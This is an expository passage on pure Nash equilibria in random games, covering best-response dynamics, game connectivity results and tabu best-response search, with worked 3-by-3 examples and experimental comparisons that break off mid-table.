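In a two-player game without ties, best-response play has only one possible path once somebody has moved, so the order of play hardly matters. With three or more players, several may want to move at the same profile, and play can leave a loop if a player whose best response leads out of it gets a turn. Heinrich and colleagues prove that, as random games grow, the chance of reaching a pure equilibrium goes to zero if the players move in a fixed rotation. In their simulations with a random order, play reaches an equilibrium in almost every game that has one, and later proofs largely confirm this.

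### A fixed rotation

Suppose that n players have m strategies each. Each player then faces one of q = mⁿ⁻¹ combinations of the others' strategies. Heinrich and colleagues prove that for three or more players, the chance that a fixed rotation reaches a pure equilibrium lies between

1/(4√(nq)) and 6n√(ln q / q).

For five players with ten strategies each, these bounds are 0.1% and 91%, too far apart to be useful for a single game. But both bounds go to zero as q grows, and q grows exponentially with the number of players.

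A rough count gives a sharper estimate of the chance of reaching an equilibrium. Under a fixed rotation, play starts to repeat once a player faces the same combination of the others' strategies for a second time, because the player gives the same reply as before. If the player last faced that combination one round earlier, none of the others has changed strategy since, so play is at an equilibrium; otherwise it is in a loop. The first repeat is about equally likely to match any earlier round, so the chance of an equilibrium is about one divided by the number of rounds before it. As in the birthday problem, that number is of order √(q/n), and the chance works out at about √(πn/(2q)). For two players this is the √(π/m) of the previous section.

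The table below compares the two orders of play when each player has ten strategies. The first row is exact, and the other figures for the rotation come from the rough count.

| Players | Combinations each player can face | Fixed rotation reaches an equilibrium | Random order reaches one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10 | 48% | 48% |
| 3 | 100 | about 20% | about 63% |
| 4 | 1,000 | about 8% | about 63% |
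| 5 | 10,000 | about 3% | about 63% |
| 10 | 1,000,000,000 | about 1 in 8,000 | about 63% |

Simulations by Heinrich and colleagues show the same pattern. Under the rotation, the dynamics succeed less often as the number of players or strategies grows, and games with the same q have roughly the same success rate. Under a random order, the success rate is already close to 63% in small games with three players. About 63% of large random games have a pure equilibrium, so the dynamics with a random order fail in very few of the games that have one.

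Wiese and Heinrich call a game convergent if best responses played in a fixed cyclic order reach an equilibrium from every starting profile. Such games can therefore be rare even though a random order of play succeeds, and their rarity also follows from the upper bound above.

### Why a random order escapes

Under a fixed rotation, the current profile and the next mover determine all future play. Under a random order, play can follow any arrow that leaves the current profile. In a random game with ten players and ten strategies each, an average of nine players want to move at a given profile, so a loop usually has many arrows leading out of it. Play stays in a loop forever only if no arrow leads out, which makes the loop a trap, or sink equilibrium.

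Traps are much rarer than loops. For example, in a game with two strategies per player, fixing the strategies of all but two players leaves a square of four profiles, which is a loop with probability 1/8. The loop is a trap only if each of the other n − 2 players also prefers to stay put at all four profiles, which has probability 1/2⁴⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾.

| Players | Four-profile loops, on average | Four-profile traps, on average |
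| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 in 8 games | 1 in 8 games |
| 3 | 0.75 per game | 1 in 21 games |
| 5 | 10 per game | 1 in 410 games |
| 10 | 1,440 per game | 1 in 3 million games |

Heinrich and colleagues also simulated orders between the two extremes. They drew a random block of turns in which every player appears at least once and repeated that block forever. In three-player games with two or three strategies each, longer blocks led to an equilibrium more often, but the successful runs took longer on average.

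### Two strategies each, with and without ties

*Pure Nash equilibria and best-response dynamics in random games* (Amiet, Collevecchio and colleagues, 2019) gives the first proof for the random order, for games with two strategies per player. The profiles of such a game are the corners of an n-dimensional cube. Each edge joins two profiles that differ only in one player's strategy, and an arrow on the edge points to the profile that player prefers. No two edges compare the same payoffs, so the directions of the arrows are independent.

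The model allows ties. Let α be the probability that two payoffs coincide. For example, α is 1/2 if every payoff is 0 or 1 with equal probability. An edge has no arrow with probability α, and points in each direction with probability (1 − α)/2. A profile is an equilibrium if no arrow leaves it, which has probability ((1 + α)/2)ⁿ, so a game has (1 + α)ⁿ equilibria on average. This average is 1 without ties and about 3,300 with 20 players and α = 1/2.

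Amiet and colleagues use percolation to find out which profiles play can reach. Percolation is a model from probability theory that keeps each edge of a network with a fixed probability and deletes the others. The reachable set grows from the starting profile by repeatedly adding every profile to which an arrow leads. At each step, only arrows from a profile already in the set to a new one matter, and each edge between two such profiles has an arrow in that direction with probability (1 − α)/2. The reachable profiles therefore have the same distribution as the connected piece containing the starting corner when percolation keeps each edge of the cube with probability (1 − α)/2. For large cubes, it was already known that one giant piece contains almost all the corners.

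Without ties, the only profiles that a typical start cannot reach in a large game are those with no incoming arrow. There is one such profile on average, and it cannot be an equilibrium, since all n arrows at an equilibrium point inwards. With ties, an equilibrium can be unreachable because all of its edges may be ties. This has probability αⁿ for each of the 2ⁿ profiles, so a game has (2α)ⁿ such equilibria on average, a number that shrinks with n if α is below 1/2 and grows if α is above it. Amiet and colleagues prove that below 1/2, best responses from a given start can reach every equilibrium in almost all large games, while above 1/2, the number of unreachable equilibria grows without limit.

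Play finds an equilibrium if it avoids traps, even if it can't reach every equilibrium. Ties make traps more common, because indifferent players don't move. A given square of profiles has no exit with probability ((1 + α)/2)⁴⁽ⁿ⁻²⁾, and the number of squares grows roughly like 2ⁿ. The expected number of four-profile traps therefore goes to zero if (1 + α)⁴ is less than 8, that is, if α is less than about 0.68. For positive α below this threshold, Amiet and colleagues prove that best responses in random order reach an equilibrium with probability approaching one. Without ties, the same holds among games that have an equilibrium.

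For α above 0.68, large games contain many traps but far more equilibria. With 20 players and α = 0.9, a game has on average about 376,000 equilibria and only about 15 four-profile traps. Collevecchio, Nguyen and Zhong (2024), in *Finding pure Nash equilibria in large random games*, prove that for every α strictly between 0 and 1, play reaches an equilibrium before any trap, again with probability approaching one.

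The proof groups nearby equilibria and traps into clusters. Play can visit a very large number of clusters, and almost certainly none of the first ones it visits contains a trap. Each visit has at least a small chance of ending at an equilibrium, and there are enough visits to make up for how small that chance is. The theorem also covers players who switch strategies at random, whether or not they gain, until they reach an equilibrium. It is therefore stronger evidence that equilibria are plentiful and well spread when there are ties than that best responses in particular are good at finding them.

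### From every profile to every equilibrium

The result of Amiet and colleagues concerns one starting profile. Even if play reaches an equilibrium from that profile, it may never reach one from others. In *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics*, Johnston, Savery and colleagues (2023) consider all starting profiles. They call a game connected if it has a pure equilibrium and best responses can lead from every non-equilibrium profile to every pure equilibrium. Every connected game is weakly acyclic, but a weakly acyclic game only needs a path from each profile to some pure equilibrium.

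Johnston and colleagues prove that among n-player games without ties that have a pure equilibrium, the share that is not connected is at most e⁻ᶜⁿ for some constant c > 0. The theorem requires that no player has more than δ√(n/ln n) strategies, where δ is another constant, so the number of players must exceed the square of the number of strategies by a growing factor. They also drew 10,000 random games with an equilibrium for each of several sizes. The share of connected games was close to one even with few players and strategies, which suggests that most such games are connected at much smaller sizes than the theorem requires.

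In the proof, a line is a set of m profiles that differ only in one player's strategy. The profile with that player's best response wins the line, and the others on the line all have arrows to it. Every profile lies on n lines and wins each with probability 1/m. Most profiles therefore win about n/m lines and lose the others, which gives them many incoming and many outgoing arrows. Johnston and colleagues show that these typical profiles can all reach one another. The remaining step is to connect the profiles with unusually few arrows to the rest. A profile that is not an equilibrium has at least one outgoing arrow, and from there play can almost certainly reach a typical profile. An equilibrium wins all its lines and so has n(m − 1) incoming arrows, at least some of which almost certainly lie on paths from typical profiles.

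Connected games are thus common, but games in which every best-response path ends are extremely rare. Johnston and colleagues show that when the other players' strategies are fixed, the best responses of any two players contain a loop with probability at least 1/8. A game with ten players and two strategies each contains 1,280 such two-player games that share no payoffs, so the chance that none of them has a loop is at most (7/8)¹²⁸⁰, or about 1 in 10⁷⁴. Potential games are at least as rare, so their convergence proofs do not apply to typical random games, where play usually reaches an equilibrium despite many loops.

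The theorem limits the scope of a well-known negative result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. They prove that if each player's next strategy depends only on that player's own payoffs and the current profile, no rule leads to a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. Play can get stuck in a loop where only one player wants to move at each profile. Suppose player 1 is that player at some profile. If player 1's payoffs were different, the same profile could be the game's only equilibrium, and a rule that always works would have to keep everyone else in place. The others don't know player 1's payoffs, so they must also stay put in the original game, and play never leaves the loop.

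Loops of this kind are very rare when there are many players, because another player almost always wants to move too. Best responses with inertia satisfy the conditions of the negative result, but they reach an equilibrium with probability one in every connected game. This is because connected games are weakly acyclic.

In a connected game, each equilibrium, including the best one, can be reached from any non-equilibrium profile by some order of play. Weak acyclicity does not guarantee this.

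### Many strategies and few players

The proof for many players fails when the number of strategies is large, because most profiles then have no incoming arrows. Johnston and colleagues treat this case separately in their 2026 paper. They fix the number of players at three or more and let the number of strategies, m, grow. Among games with an equilibrium, the share that are connected then approaches a limit slightly below 100%, about 98.7% for three players and 99.998% for four.

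Tracing best responses backwards from an equilibrium shows why. The equilibrium wins n lines. Each line contains m − 1 other profiles, and each of these wins any one of its n − 1 other lines with probability 1/m. A line therefore leads back to about n − 1 further lines on average, each of those to about n − 1 more, and so on, forming a tree. The number of branches varies at random, so the tree can die out early, and then only a few profiles can reach the equilibrium.

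With two players, a line has one child on average, so its family tree always dies out. This fits the finding that best responses rarely reach an equilibrium in large two-player games. With three players, a line has two children on average, and its tree dies out with probability 0.203. An equilibrium is cut off only if the trees of all three of its lines die out, which has probability 0.203³, or about 0.8%.

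A game with a cut-off equilibrium is not connected, but play may still find another equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues prove that the number of equilibria that every non-equilibrium profile can reach and the number that are cut off are asymptotically independent Poisson variables. With three players, their means are about 0.992 and 0.008, so in about 0.5% of games with an equilibrium, every equilibrium is cut off. Heinrich and colleagues had conjectured that with more than two players, a random order almost surely finds an equilibrium if there is one, as either the number of players or the number of strategies grows. With exactly three players and a growing number of strategies, the probability instead approaches about 99.5%, a difference too small to show up in their simulations.

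Johnston and colleagues combine their two papers to prove that, as the number of players grows, the share of connected games approaches one for any number of strategies. This more general result no longer guarantees that the share of unconnected games shrinks exponentially fast.

### Reachable is not the same as reached soon

None of these theorems about connected games bounds how long play takes to reach an equilibrium. Johnston and colleagues note this, and they expect best responses with inertia to take exponential time.

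Suppose a player in a random game without ties has just moved to a best response, and the resulting profile is new. This profile is an equilibrium if the other n − 1 players are also playing best responses, which has probability 1/mⁿ⁻¹. By a rough count, play therefore needs on the order of mⁿ⁻¹ turns to reach an equilibrium. Each turn can require m − 1 new payoff evaluations, so the total is comparable to the mⁿ evaluations needed to fill the whole table.

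For five players with ten strategies each, the count gives:

| Method | Turns | Evaluations | Chance of finding an equilibrium |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed rotation, until play repeats | about 280 | about 2,500 | about 3% |
| Random order, until play stops | about 10,000 | a large part of the table | about 63% |
| Checking every profile | – | 100,000 | 63%, and it finds all of them |

The fixed rotation uses only 2,500 evaluations, but it has a 3% chance of finding an equilibrium, so it also needs about 90,000 evaluations per equilibrium found. The order of play changes how long the search can continue before it gets stuck, but it does not make any single best response more likely to reach an equilibrium. In the 37% of games without a pure equilibrium, checking every profile proves that there is none, while a random order would go on forever.

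The number of equilibria matters more than the order of play. Random potential games have so many equilibria that best responses soon reach one, and ties have a similar effect. Collevecchio and colleagues simulated games with 15 players and two strategies each, with 500 runs per setting, and counted the steps to an equilibrium in runs that avoided traps. The median fell as α rose from 0.5 to 0.9, and best responses were typically faster than random switching. But even a blind search finds an equilibrium quickly in these games, because about one in 75 of the 32,768 profiles is an equilibrium at α = 0.5, and nearly one in two at α = 0.9.

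## How tabu best-response search works

In a large random game, players who take turns best-responding in a fixed order usually end up in a loop. A random order escapes most loops, but it may need about as many evaluations as checking every profile. Tabu best-response search addresses loops by keeping a list of visited profiles and forbidding the players to return to them. The idea comes from optimisation, where the list has a slightly different purpose.

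### Tabu search in optimisation

An optimisation problem has a single objective, such as a cost to minimise. The simplest search, hill climbing, changes the current solution a little at a time and accepts only improvements. It stops at the first solution that no small change improves, which may be far from the best one. Glover (1986), in *Future Paths for Integer Programming and Links to Artificial Intelligence*, described tabu search as a way to carry on from there. It has three rules:

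- At each step, make the best move available, even if it makes the solution worse.
- Keep a list of recent moves and forbid their reversal. When the list is full, the oldest entry drops off and the search may make that move again.
- Lift the ban for an exceptionally good move, for example one that leads to a better solution than any found so far. This is called aspiration.

Suppose a search looks for the highest point in this row and can move one position at a time:

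| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Height | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 7 |

From position 1, the search climbs to position 3, where both neighbours are lower and position 2 is the better of them. Without a tabu list, the search would then alternate between positions 2 and 3 forever. If the list holds the last two positions the search left, it has to go on to 4, then 5, then 6.

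Glover (1989) explains in *Tabu Search-Part I* that the list usually records only some features of each move, not whole solutions, which saves memory and makes the list quicker to check. In a search for a short round trip through several cities, for example, an entry can be a single link that the search has just dropped from the route. This entry also forbids solutions that contain the link but that the search has never visited. Aspiration is useful because one of these solutions may be the best yet. If the list held whole solutions, a rule that lifts the ban only for a new best would never apply, because the search would already have visited everything on the list.

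The length of the list matters too. In Glover's 1986 tests on assigning disk packs to computer channels, the search could repeat itself indefinitely when the list had four or fewer entries. With four entries, the cycles were typically 14 to 30 moves long, and with five they disappeared. Across several applications, a length of about seven worked best. On sixteen of the channel problems, which were minimization problems, hill climbing's solutions had objective values on average nearly fifteen times as high as those from tabu search.

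### What changes in a game

Hill climbing cannot cycle, because the objective improves at every step. Cycles become possible only when the search accepts worse moves. In a game, best responses can cycle even when each move improves the moving player's payoff, because the players have different payoffs.

The goal also differs from that of tabu search in optimisation, which is to escape solutions that no single change improves. In a game, the aim is to find a profile that no single player wants to change, because that is a pure equilibrium. In potential games, these profiles are also the local maxima of the potential, so hill climbing on the potential ends at an equilibrium without a tabu list.

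Without a common objective, the "best" move has to mean the best move for the player making it. When the row player moves from (T,C) to (M,C) in the 3-by-3 game, one player gains 1 and the other loses 1, so neither profile is better overall. An aspiration rule also has no "best solution so far" to use. It could rank profiles by regret, but computing the regret of a single profile takes up to 46 evaluations in a game with five players and ten strategies each. It could instead compare the mover's new payoff with that player's highest payoff so far. This takes much less computation, but a high payoff for one player doesn't mean that the others will keep their strategies.

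Games are easier than optimisation problems in one respect, because the same 46 evaluations can prove that a profile is an equilibrium. In optimisation, comparing a solution with its neighbours usually doesn't show whether a better one exists elsewhere.

### Sureka and Wurman's algorithm

Sureka and Wurman (2005) applied tabu search to games in *Using Tabu Best-Response Search to Find Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria*. *Techniques For Finding Nash Equilibria In Combinatorial Auctions* (2005), a doctoral thesis on auctions in which people can bid for packages of items, gives the motive. Ten items can form 1,023 packages, and a strategy may include a bid on each. The number of strategies grows exponentially with the number of items, and computing the bidders' payoffs for even one combination of strategies takes a lot of computation. It is therefore impractical to fill in the whole payoff table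 before searching for an equilibrium.

Finding even one best response can take a lot of computation, since a bidder may have too many possible replies to test them all. In related work, Sureka and Wurman use tabu search to look for one player's best reply to fixed bids by the others. They also try genetic algorithms, which combine and alter good candidates to produce new ones.

Jordan and colleagues describe the algorithm for whole games as follows:

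1. Start from an arbitrary profile, which becomes the active profile.
2. Select a player.
3. Among this player's allowed deviations, find the one that pays them most and make the resulting profile active.
4. Update the tabu list. With explicit memory, add the whole profile that the player has just left. With attribute memory, add only the strategy that the player has just dropped, which they may then not choose again.
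5. Stop if the active profile is a pure equilibrium. Otherwise go back to step 2.

In this account, the selected player must change strategy, even if the current one is already a best response. Kiekintveld (2008), in *Empirical Game-Theoretic Methods for Strategy Design and Analysis in Complex Games*, instead describes players who move only when they gain. Neither account includes a limit on the tabu list's length or an aspiration rule in Glover's sense. In Jordan and colleagues' own pseudocode, the players take turns and the list only grows.

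Here is a run of the forced version with explicit memory in the 3-by-3 game, starting at (T,L) with the column player to move. Each payoff is for the player making the move.

| Active profile | Mover | Allowed replies | Next profile | Profiles evaluated so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (T,L) | column | C pays 2, R pays 0 | (T,C) | 3 |
| (T,C) | row | M pays 2, B pays 0 | (M,C) | 5 |
| (M,C) | column | L pays 2, R pays 0 | (M,L) | 7 |
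| (M,L) | row | only B, which pays 0 | (B,L) | 8 |
| (B,L) | column | C pays 0, R pays 3 | (B,R) | 9 |

Ordinary best responses would cycle through the upper left block forever. The tabu list stops the row player from returning to (T,L) on the fourth move, so the row player has to switch to B, and their payoff drops from 1 to 0. The column player's best reply to B is R. The search finds the equilibrium after five moves, but by then it has evaluated all nine profiles, so it saves no evaluations compared with filling in the table.

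Whether the search finds the equilibrium also depends on how it starts. If the column player moves first from (T,R), the search goes to (T,C), (M,C), (M,L) and (T,L). The column player's only alternatives there are (T,C) and (T,R), and both are on the tabu list. The steps above don't cover this case. If the column player may pass, the row player has to switch to B and the column player then switches to R, which reaches the equilibrium at (B,R). If the search stops at (T,L) instead, it misses the equilibrium.

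An explicit list that drops old entries must also be long enough to break a loop. On a loop of four profiles, the next profile is the one that play left three moves ago, so a list with two entries has no effect. In general, breaking a loop of L profiles takes a list of at least L − 1 entries. With five players and ten strategies each, a fixed rotation takes about 280 turns to start repeating, by the rough count in the previous section. Many loops will then have more than a hundred profiles, and a list of seven would have no effect on them.

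### Moving only for a gain

When nobody knows the equilibria in advance, the forced version can move away from one. At the equilibrium (B,R), the next player would have to switch to an action with a payoff of 0, and (B,R) would go on the tabu list. If the list were permanent, the search could never return to (B,R).

Sureka and Wurman didn't have this problem in their experiments, because they knew the equilibria of their test games and could stop as soon as one became active. In an unknown game, the search has to check whether the active profile is an equilibrium. For example, when a player moves to a best response in a game with five players and ten strategies each, the search has evaluated the ten profiles that differ only in this player's strategy. It may need up to 36 more evaluations to find out whether any of the other four players wants to move.

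Jordan and colleagues therefore changed the rule so that a player moves only if an allowed deviation strictly raises their payoff. Otherwise, the active profile stays the same and the next player takes a turn. A profile goes on the list only when a player leaves it for a gain, so an equilibrium never goes on it. If the search arrives at an equilibrium, one round of turns confirms it.

But this change makes the search fail in the example. From (T,L), with the column player first, the search again goes to (T,C), (M,C) and (M,L). The row player would like to switch to T, but (T,L) is on the tabu list, and switching to B would lower its payoff from 1 to 0. The column player doesn't want to switch. So the search stays at (M,L), which has a regret of 1. It has evaluated every profile except (B,R).

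In ordinary best-response dynamics, a full round without a move proves that the profile is an equilibrium. This no longer holds with a tabu list, because the list may have forbidden a player's improving move. The search can still check whether (M,L) is an equilibrium by computing its regret, since by then it has evaluated every deviation from (M,L), including the forbidden one.

A longer tabu list or a different order of play would not have gotten this version out of the upper left block, because every move raises the mover's payoff and no such move leads out of the block. The forced version gets out because a player accepts a lower payoff.

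If better responses do lead out of a loop, the gain-only version can find the exit. In this game from an earlier section, best responses cycle through the upper left block:

| | L | C | R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **T** | 1, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 2 |
| **M** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **B** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 4, 4 |

Starting at (T,L) with the row player, the search goes to (M,L), (M,C) and (T,C). The column player's best response is then L, which the tabu list forbids, so the column player chooses the next best reply, R, which still raises the payoff from 1 to 2. The row player then switches to B, and the search ends at the equilibrium (B,R). With the tabu list, a best-response search sometimes accepts second-best improvements. This should help in large two-player random games, where Amiet and colleagues proved that better responses almost always find an equilibrium if there is one. However, their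 theorem is about improvements drawn at random, and a search with a permanent list can still get stuck.

Jordan and colleagues added an exception for a player whose deviations are all on the list. This player may still move to their best response if it gives a higher payoff than their current strategy. The exception keeps the search going, but it means the list has no effect in games where everyone has two strategies. Each player then has only one possible deviation, so the exception applies whenever that deviation is on the list, and the search is the same as best-response dynamics.

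In the game with three copying players, each player wants to match the one before them in the circle. If they move in the order 3, 2, 1 from HLL, they cycle through six profiles forever, even with a tabu list that has this exception. Without the exception, the list blocks player 3's move from HLH back to HLL. The turn then passes to player 2, who leaves the cycle by switching to High to match player 1, and the search ends at the equilibrium HHH.

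### Restarting when stuck

Kiekintveld's version has no such exception. If a full round passes without an allowed improvement, the search records the regret of the active profile and restarts from a random one. It also restarts after confirming an equilibrium, because finding more equilibria is sometimes useful. The search keeps its tabu list when it restarts.

In the 3-by-3 game, the search above gets stuck at (M,L) with (T,L), (T,C) and (M,C) on the list. Suppose it restarts with the row player to move. If it restarts at (B,R), it confirms the equilibrium. From (T,R) or (M,R), the row player moves to B and reaches the equilibrium. From (B,C), the row player would prefer M or T, but (M,C) and (T,C) are both on the list, so the turn passes to the column player, who moves to R. The search therefore succeeds from four of the nine starting profiles, compared with three if the list were empty.

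Repeated restarts also find an equilibrium with probability 1 in any game that has one. Each run ends, because every move except possibly the first puts a new profile on the list. Equilibria never get on the list, so a restart that lands on one will confirm it. If a game has an equilibrium, each restart therefore has a chance of at least 1/mⁿ of finding one, and the average number of restarts needed is at most mⁿ, or 100,000 for five players with ten strategies each. This bound is no better than the one for drawing profiles at random and checking them, so any advantage has to come from the moves between restarts, which may lead to an equilibrium from many more starting profiles.

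Kiekintveld also tries to reduce the number of evaluations each reply needs. Finding an exact best response among ten strategies takes up to nine new evaluations, but finding an improvement may take only one or two. Two settings control when the search may settle for an improvement: the smallest gain it will accept and the number of deviations it has to test first. Kiekintveld calls the smallest acceptable gain the aspiration level, a term that here has nothing to do with lifting a ban. If either setting is infinite, the search always computes an exact best response.

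If the search stops early, the order in which it tests deviations matters. Kiekintveld's heuristic starts with the strategies that have the highest average payoff in the profiles evaluated so far. This order should find improvements sooner in games where some strategies are good against almost anything. It cannot help if all payoffs are independent, because the payoffs at one profile carry no information about those at another. Confirming an equilibrium still requires testing every deviation, so the heuristic only saves evaluations at profiles that the search is about to leave.

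### Forbidding strategies instead of profiles

With attribute memory, the list holds single strategies, so each entry forbids far more. In a game with five players and ten strategies each, an explicit entry rules out one of the 100,000 profiles, while an attribute entry stops the player concerned from moving to any of 10,000 profiles. The search has probably visited very few of those 10,000.

This can rule out the equilibrium before the search gets anywhere near it. Take the forced version in the original 3-by-3 game, with a permanent attribute list, and start at (B,L) with the row player. T is the best reply, so the row player switches to T, and B goes on the list. The row player can never choose B again, so the search can no longer reach (B,R). It continues as follows:

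(B,L) → (T,L) → (T,C) → (M,C) → (M,R).

At (M,R) the row player has already dropped both B and T, and the search stops. Both players get 0 there, although a single forbidden move would reach the equilibrium.

An aspiration rule that lifts the ban when a reply would give the mover a new highest payoff would let the search reach the equilibrium here. At (M,R), the row player would get 3 by returning to B, more than at any earlier point in the search. The rule requires extra computation, because the search has to evaluate forbidden replies to find out whether they qualify.

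The search also works with a shorter list that holds only the last strategy each player dropped. The first four moves are the same, but by the time play reaches (M,R), T has replaced B as the row player's forbidden strategy. The row player can go back to B, and the search finds (B,R) on its fifth move. This success has little to do with the payoffs, because each player has three strategies, with one in use and one forbidden, which leaves only one possible reply after their first move. The players rotate through their strategies, and the equilibrium happens to be on their path.

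A permanent attribute list also keeps the search short, because no player can drop the same strategy twice. With n players and m strategies each, the search ends after at most n(m − 1) moves and needs at most n·m(m − 1)/2 + 1 evaluations.

| Players | Strategies each | Profiles | Most moves | Most evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 45 | 226 |
| 10 | 10 | 10,000,000,000 | 90 | 451 |

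In a random game with ten players and ten strategies each, a profile that a player has just moved to has at most about a one in a billion chance of being an equilibrium, so ninety moves have roughly a 1 in 11 million chance of finding one. A permanent attribute list makes sense only if the game has many equilibria or the search restarts many times with an empty list. Otherwise old entries have to expire, and the right list length depends on the number of strategies. The search can fall into longer loops if the list is too short, and players run out of choices if it is too long.

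### What would guarantee success

A tabu list prevents certain kinds of repetition, but it does not ensure that the search finds an equilibrium. The examples show that the search can run out of allowed moves, wait at a profile where the only improvement is forbidden, or rule out the equilibrium itself.

Most versions of tabu search only partly prevent repetition. Glover notes in the 1989 paper that the only complete protection against cycling is to check whether the search has visited a solution before, which usually takes more memory and effort than is convenient. Glover also shows that tabu search must reach an optimum in finitely many steps if there are finitely many solutions, some sequence of moves leads from the start to an optimum, and the list records whole solutions and may grow without limit. If every available move is forbidden, the search releases the oldest entries first.

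A similar rule works for the forced version in a game if the next mover is chosen at random. Among the replies that lead to unvisited profiles, the mover takes the best one. If there are none, they take the reply whose profile the search visited longest ago. Because the game is finite, the search visits some profile s infinitely often. For any neighbouring profile t, the player who could move from s to t gets infinitely many turns at s with probability one. Each time they choose another reply, its profile becomes more recently visited than t. They have only m − 1 replies, so t eventually becomes their only unvisited option or the one visited longest ago, and they must choose it. The search therefore visits t infinitely often too. Since single deviations connect all the profiles of a game, the search visits every profile, including every equilibrium, with probability one.

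Choosing the mover at random is necessary. Suppose three players with two strategies each have to move in the order 1, 2, 3. From LLL, they can only go to HLL, HHL, HHH, LHH, LLH and back to LLL, whatever the payoffs are. If the only equilibrium is LHL, they will never reach it, however long their memory is.

One can also run the gain-only version with unlimited memory until it gets stuck, then restart it from a profile that has not been active yet. This finds every equilibrium after at most mⁿ restarts, without randomness.

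Both methods in effect check the whole table in an order suggested by the payoffs. For games with ten players and ten strategies each, a list of visited profiles could grow to ten billion entries, whereas an attribute list never needs more than a hundred. If each evaluation is a slow simulation, memory is a smaller problem than the number of evaluations, because the search needs to store every result anyway and can mark the visited profiles in the same record. In a game without a pure equilibrium, a search that never stops too early has to evaluate every profile. Jordan and colleagues accepted that their version might miss an equilibrium and stopped it after as many iterations as the game has profiles.

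Randomness can replace much of the memory, and some rules that use only the last two rounds of play still eventually find a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. For optimisation, *Some Convergence Results for Probabilistic Tabu Search* shows that several versions of tabu search with random elements have convergence properties like those of simulated annealing, a method that accepts worse moves with a probability that falls over time. These guarantees may have little practical value. Glover noted in 1986 that nobody had shown that achieving annealing's guarantee takes less effort than checking every solution.

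Glover also reports a test of the trade-off. One version of tabu search kept more elaborate records, which could ensure that the search eventually examined every solution without cycling. On a covering problem, in which the moves raise or lower whole-number variables, it did worse than the simple list that forgets old entries. That is only one problem, and in optimisation a good solution can be enough even if it isn't the best. An approximate solution is less useful to someone who needs an exact equilibrium, so the case for complete records is stronger in games.

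## Experiments comparing tabu search with its rivals

No theorem gives the number of payoff evaluations that tabu best-response search needs in a typical game, so the evidence for it comes from experiments. Sureka and Wurman ran the first in 2005. Jordan and colleagues compared the method with minimum-regret-first search in 2008, and Kiekintveld's 2008 thesis added a third method that also accepts mixed equilibria.

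### Counting steps and counting profiles

All three experiments use the revealed-payoff model, in which each query returns the exact payoffs of one profile, but their measures differ. Jordan and colleagues explain that Sureka and Wurman counted the search steps until an equilibrium became the active profile. According to *Learning Equilibria of Games via Payoff Queries*, most of their test games had five players with ten strategies each.

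When a game's payoffs are unknown, the number of profiles a search evaluates measures its work better than the number of steps it takes. Suppose a search in a game of that size reaches an equilibrium on its twentieth step. Each best response needs up to nine new evaluations, so the search may have evaluated 181 profiles, including the starting one. Confirming the equilibrium takes up to 36 more, for a total of 217. Jordan and colleagues and Kiekintveld therefore count the profiles evaluated until the search has confirmed an equilibrium, and the rest of this section uses the same measure. Step counts from 2005 can't be converted to it without knowing how many evaluations each step reused.

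### Choosing the test games

Both 2008 experiments draw most of their games from GAMUT, a program that generates test games. For *Run the GAMUT*, Nudelman, Wortman and colleagues searched several hundred books and papers and found 122 kinds of game that researchers had considered interesting. Payoffs drawn uniformly at random are not enough for testing, because they would produce a game of any of these kinds with probability zero. In a common-interest game, for example, both players' payoffs must be equal at every profile, and independent draws from a continuous range have zero probability of being equal.

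Researchers found procedures for generating 71 of the 122 kinds of game, and 35 parameterised generators cover all 71. They then tested three standard algorithms for computing Nash equilibria on 22 types of game of fixed size. Running times varied enormously between types. On games with six players and five strategies each, one algorithm was faster on 67% of the games and another on 25%, so neither was reliably better. A method's average performance on random games is therefore poor evidence of how it would perform on auctions or traffic games.

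### Minimum-regret-first search

Tabu search follows the players' moves. Minimum-regret-first search instead jumps to whichever profile currently looks closest to equilibrium. For each evaluated profile, it keeps a lower bound on regret, which is the largest gain among the deviations evaluated so far. The bound is zero if no known deviation pays, and it can only rise as the search learns more. The method repeats these steps:

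1. Select the profile with the lowest bound among those that still have unevaluated deviations.
2. Evaluate one of these deviations.
3. Add the new profile to the list of candidates and update the bounds of its neighbours.
4. If all deviations from a profile are now known, its bound is its exact regret, and the profile is confirmed.

Here is a run in the 3-by-3 game from the earlier sections, starting at (T,L). When several profiles have the same bound, the choice among them is arbitrary.

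| Selected profile and its bound | Deviation evaluated | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (T,L), 0 | (T,C) | the column player gains 1, so (T,L) rises to 1 |
| (T,C), 0 | (M,C) | the row player gains 1, so (T,C) rises to 1 |
| (M,C), 0 | (M,L) | the column player gains 1, so (M,C) rises to 1; (M,L) starts at 1 |
| (T,L), 1 | (T,R) | no gain; (T,R) starts at 2 |
| (T,L), 1 | (B,L) | no gain; (T,L) is confirmed with regret 1 |
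| (T,C), 1 | (B,C) | no gain; (T,C) is confirmed with regret 1 |
| (M,C), 1 | (M,R) | no gain; (M,C) and (M,L) are confirmed with regret 1 |
| (T,R), 2 | (B,R) | (B,R) has a bound of 0 and no unevaluated deviations, so it is an equilibrium |

The search at first follows the same cycle as best-response dynamics, but leaves it once the four profiles in the upper left block are confirmed. It finds the equilibrium only after evaluating all nine profiles, as the forced version of tabu search did from the same start. However, it has a confirmed profile with regret 1 after evaluating six.

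The choice of deviation in step 2 matters because the sooner the search finds a large gain, the sooner it can drop a bad candidate. Jordan and colleagues record how often each player's switch to each strategy has been an improvement so far, and test the most successful switches first.

If minimum-regret-first search runs long enough, it confirms every profile in the game, so it cannot miss an equilibrium. The version of tabu search that Jordan and colleagues used, which had no restarts, can miss one.

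### Random games with five players

Jordan and colleagues drew 20 random games with five strategies per player and 20 with ten, with payoffs uniform between −100 and 100. In each group, 12 games (60%) had a pure equilibrium, close to the 63% expected in theory. They ran each method 100 times on each of these games, from random starting profiles. They also tested 20 congestion games in which four players each choose a subset of four facilities. The figures are shares of all profiles, with the median in brackets.

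| Game | Profiles | Fewest needed to confirm | Tabu search | Minimum-regret-first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random, 5 players, 5 strategies | 3,125 | 21 | 52.3% (49.3%) | 53.4% (52.1%) |
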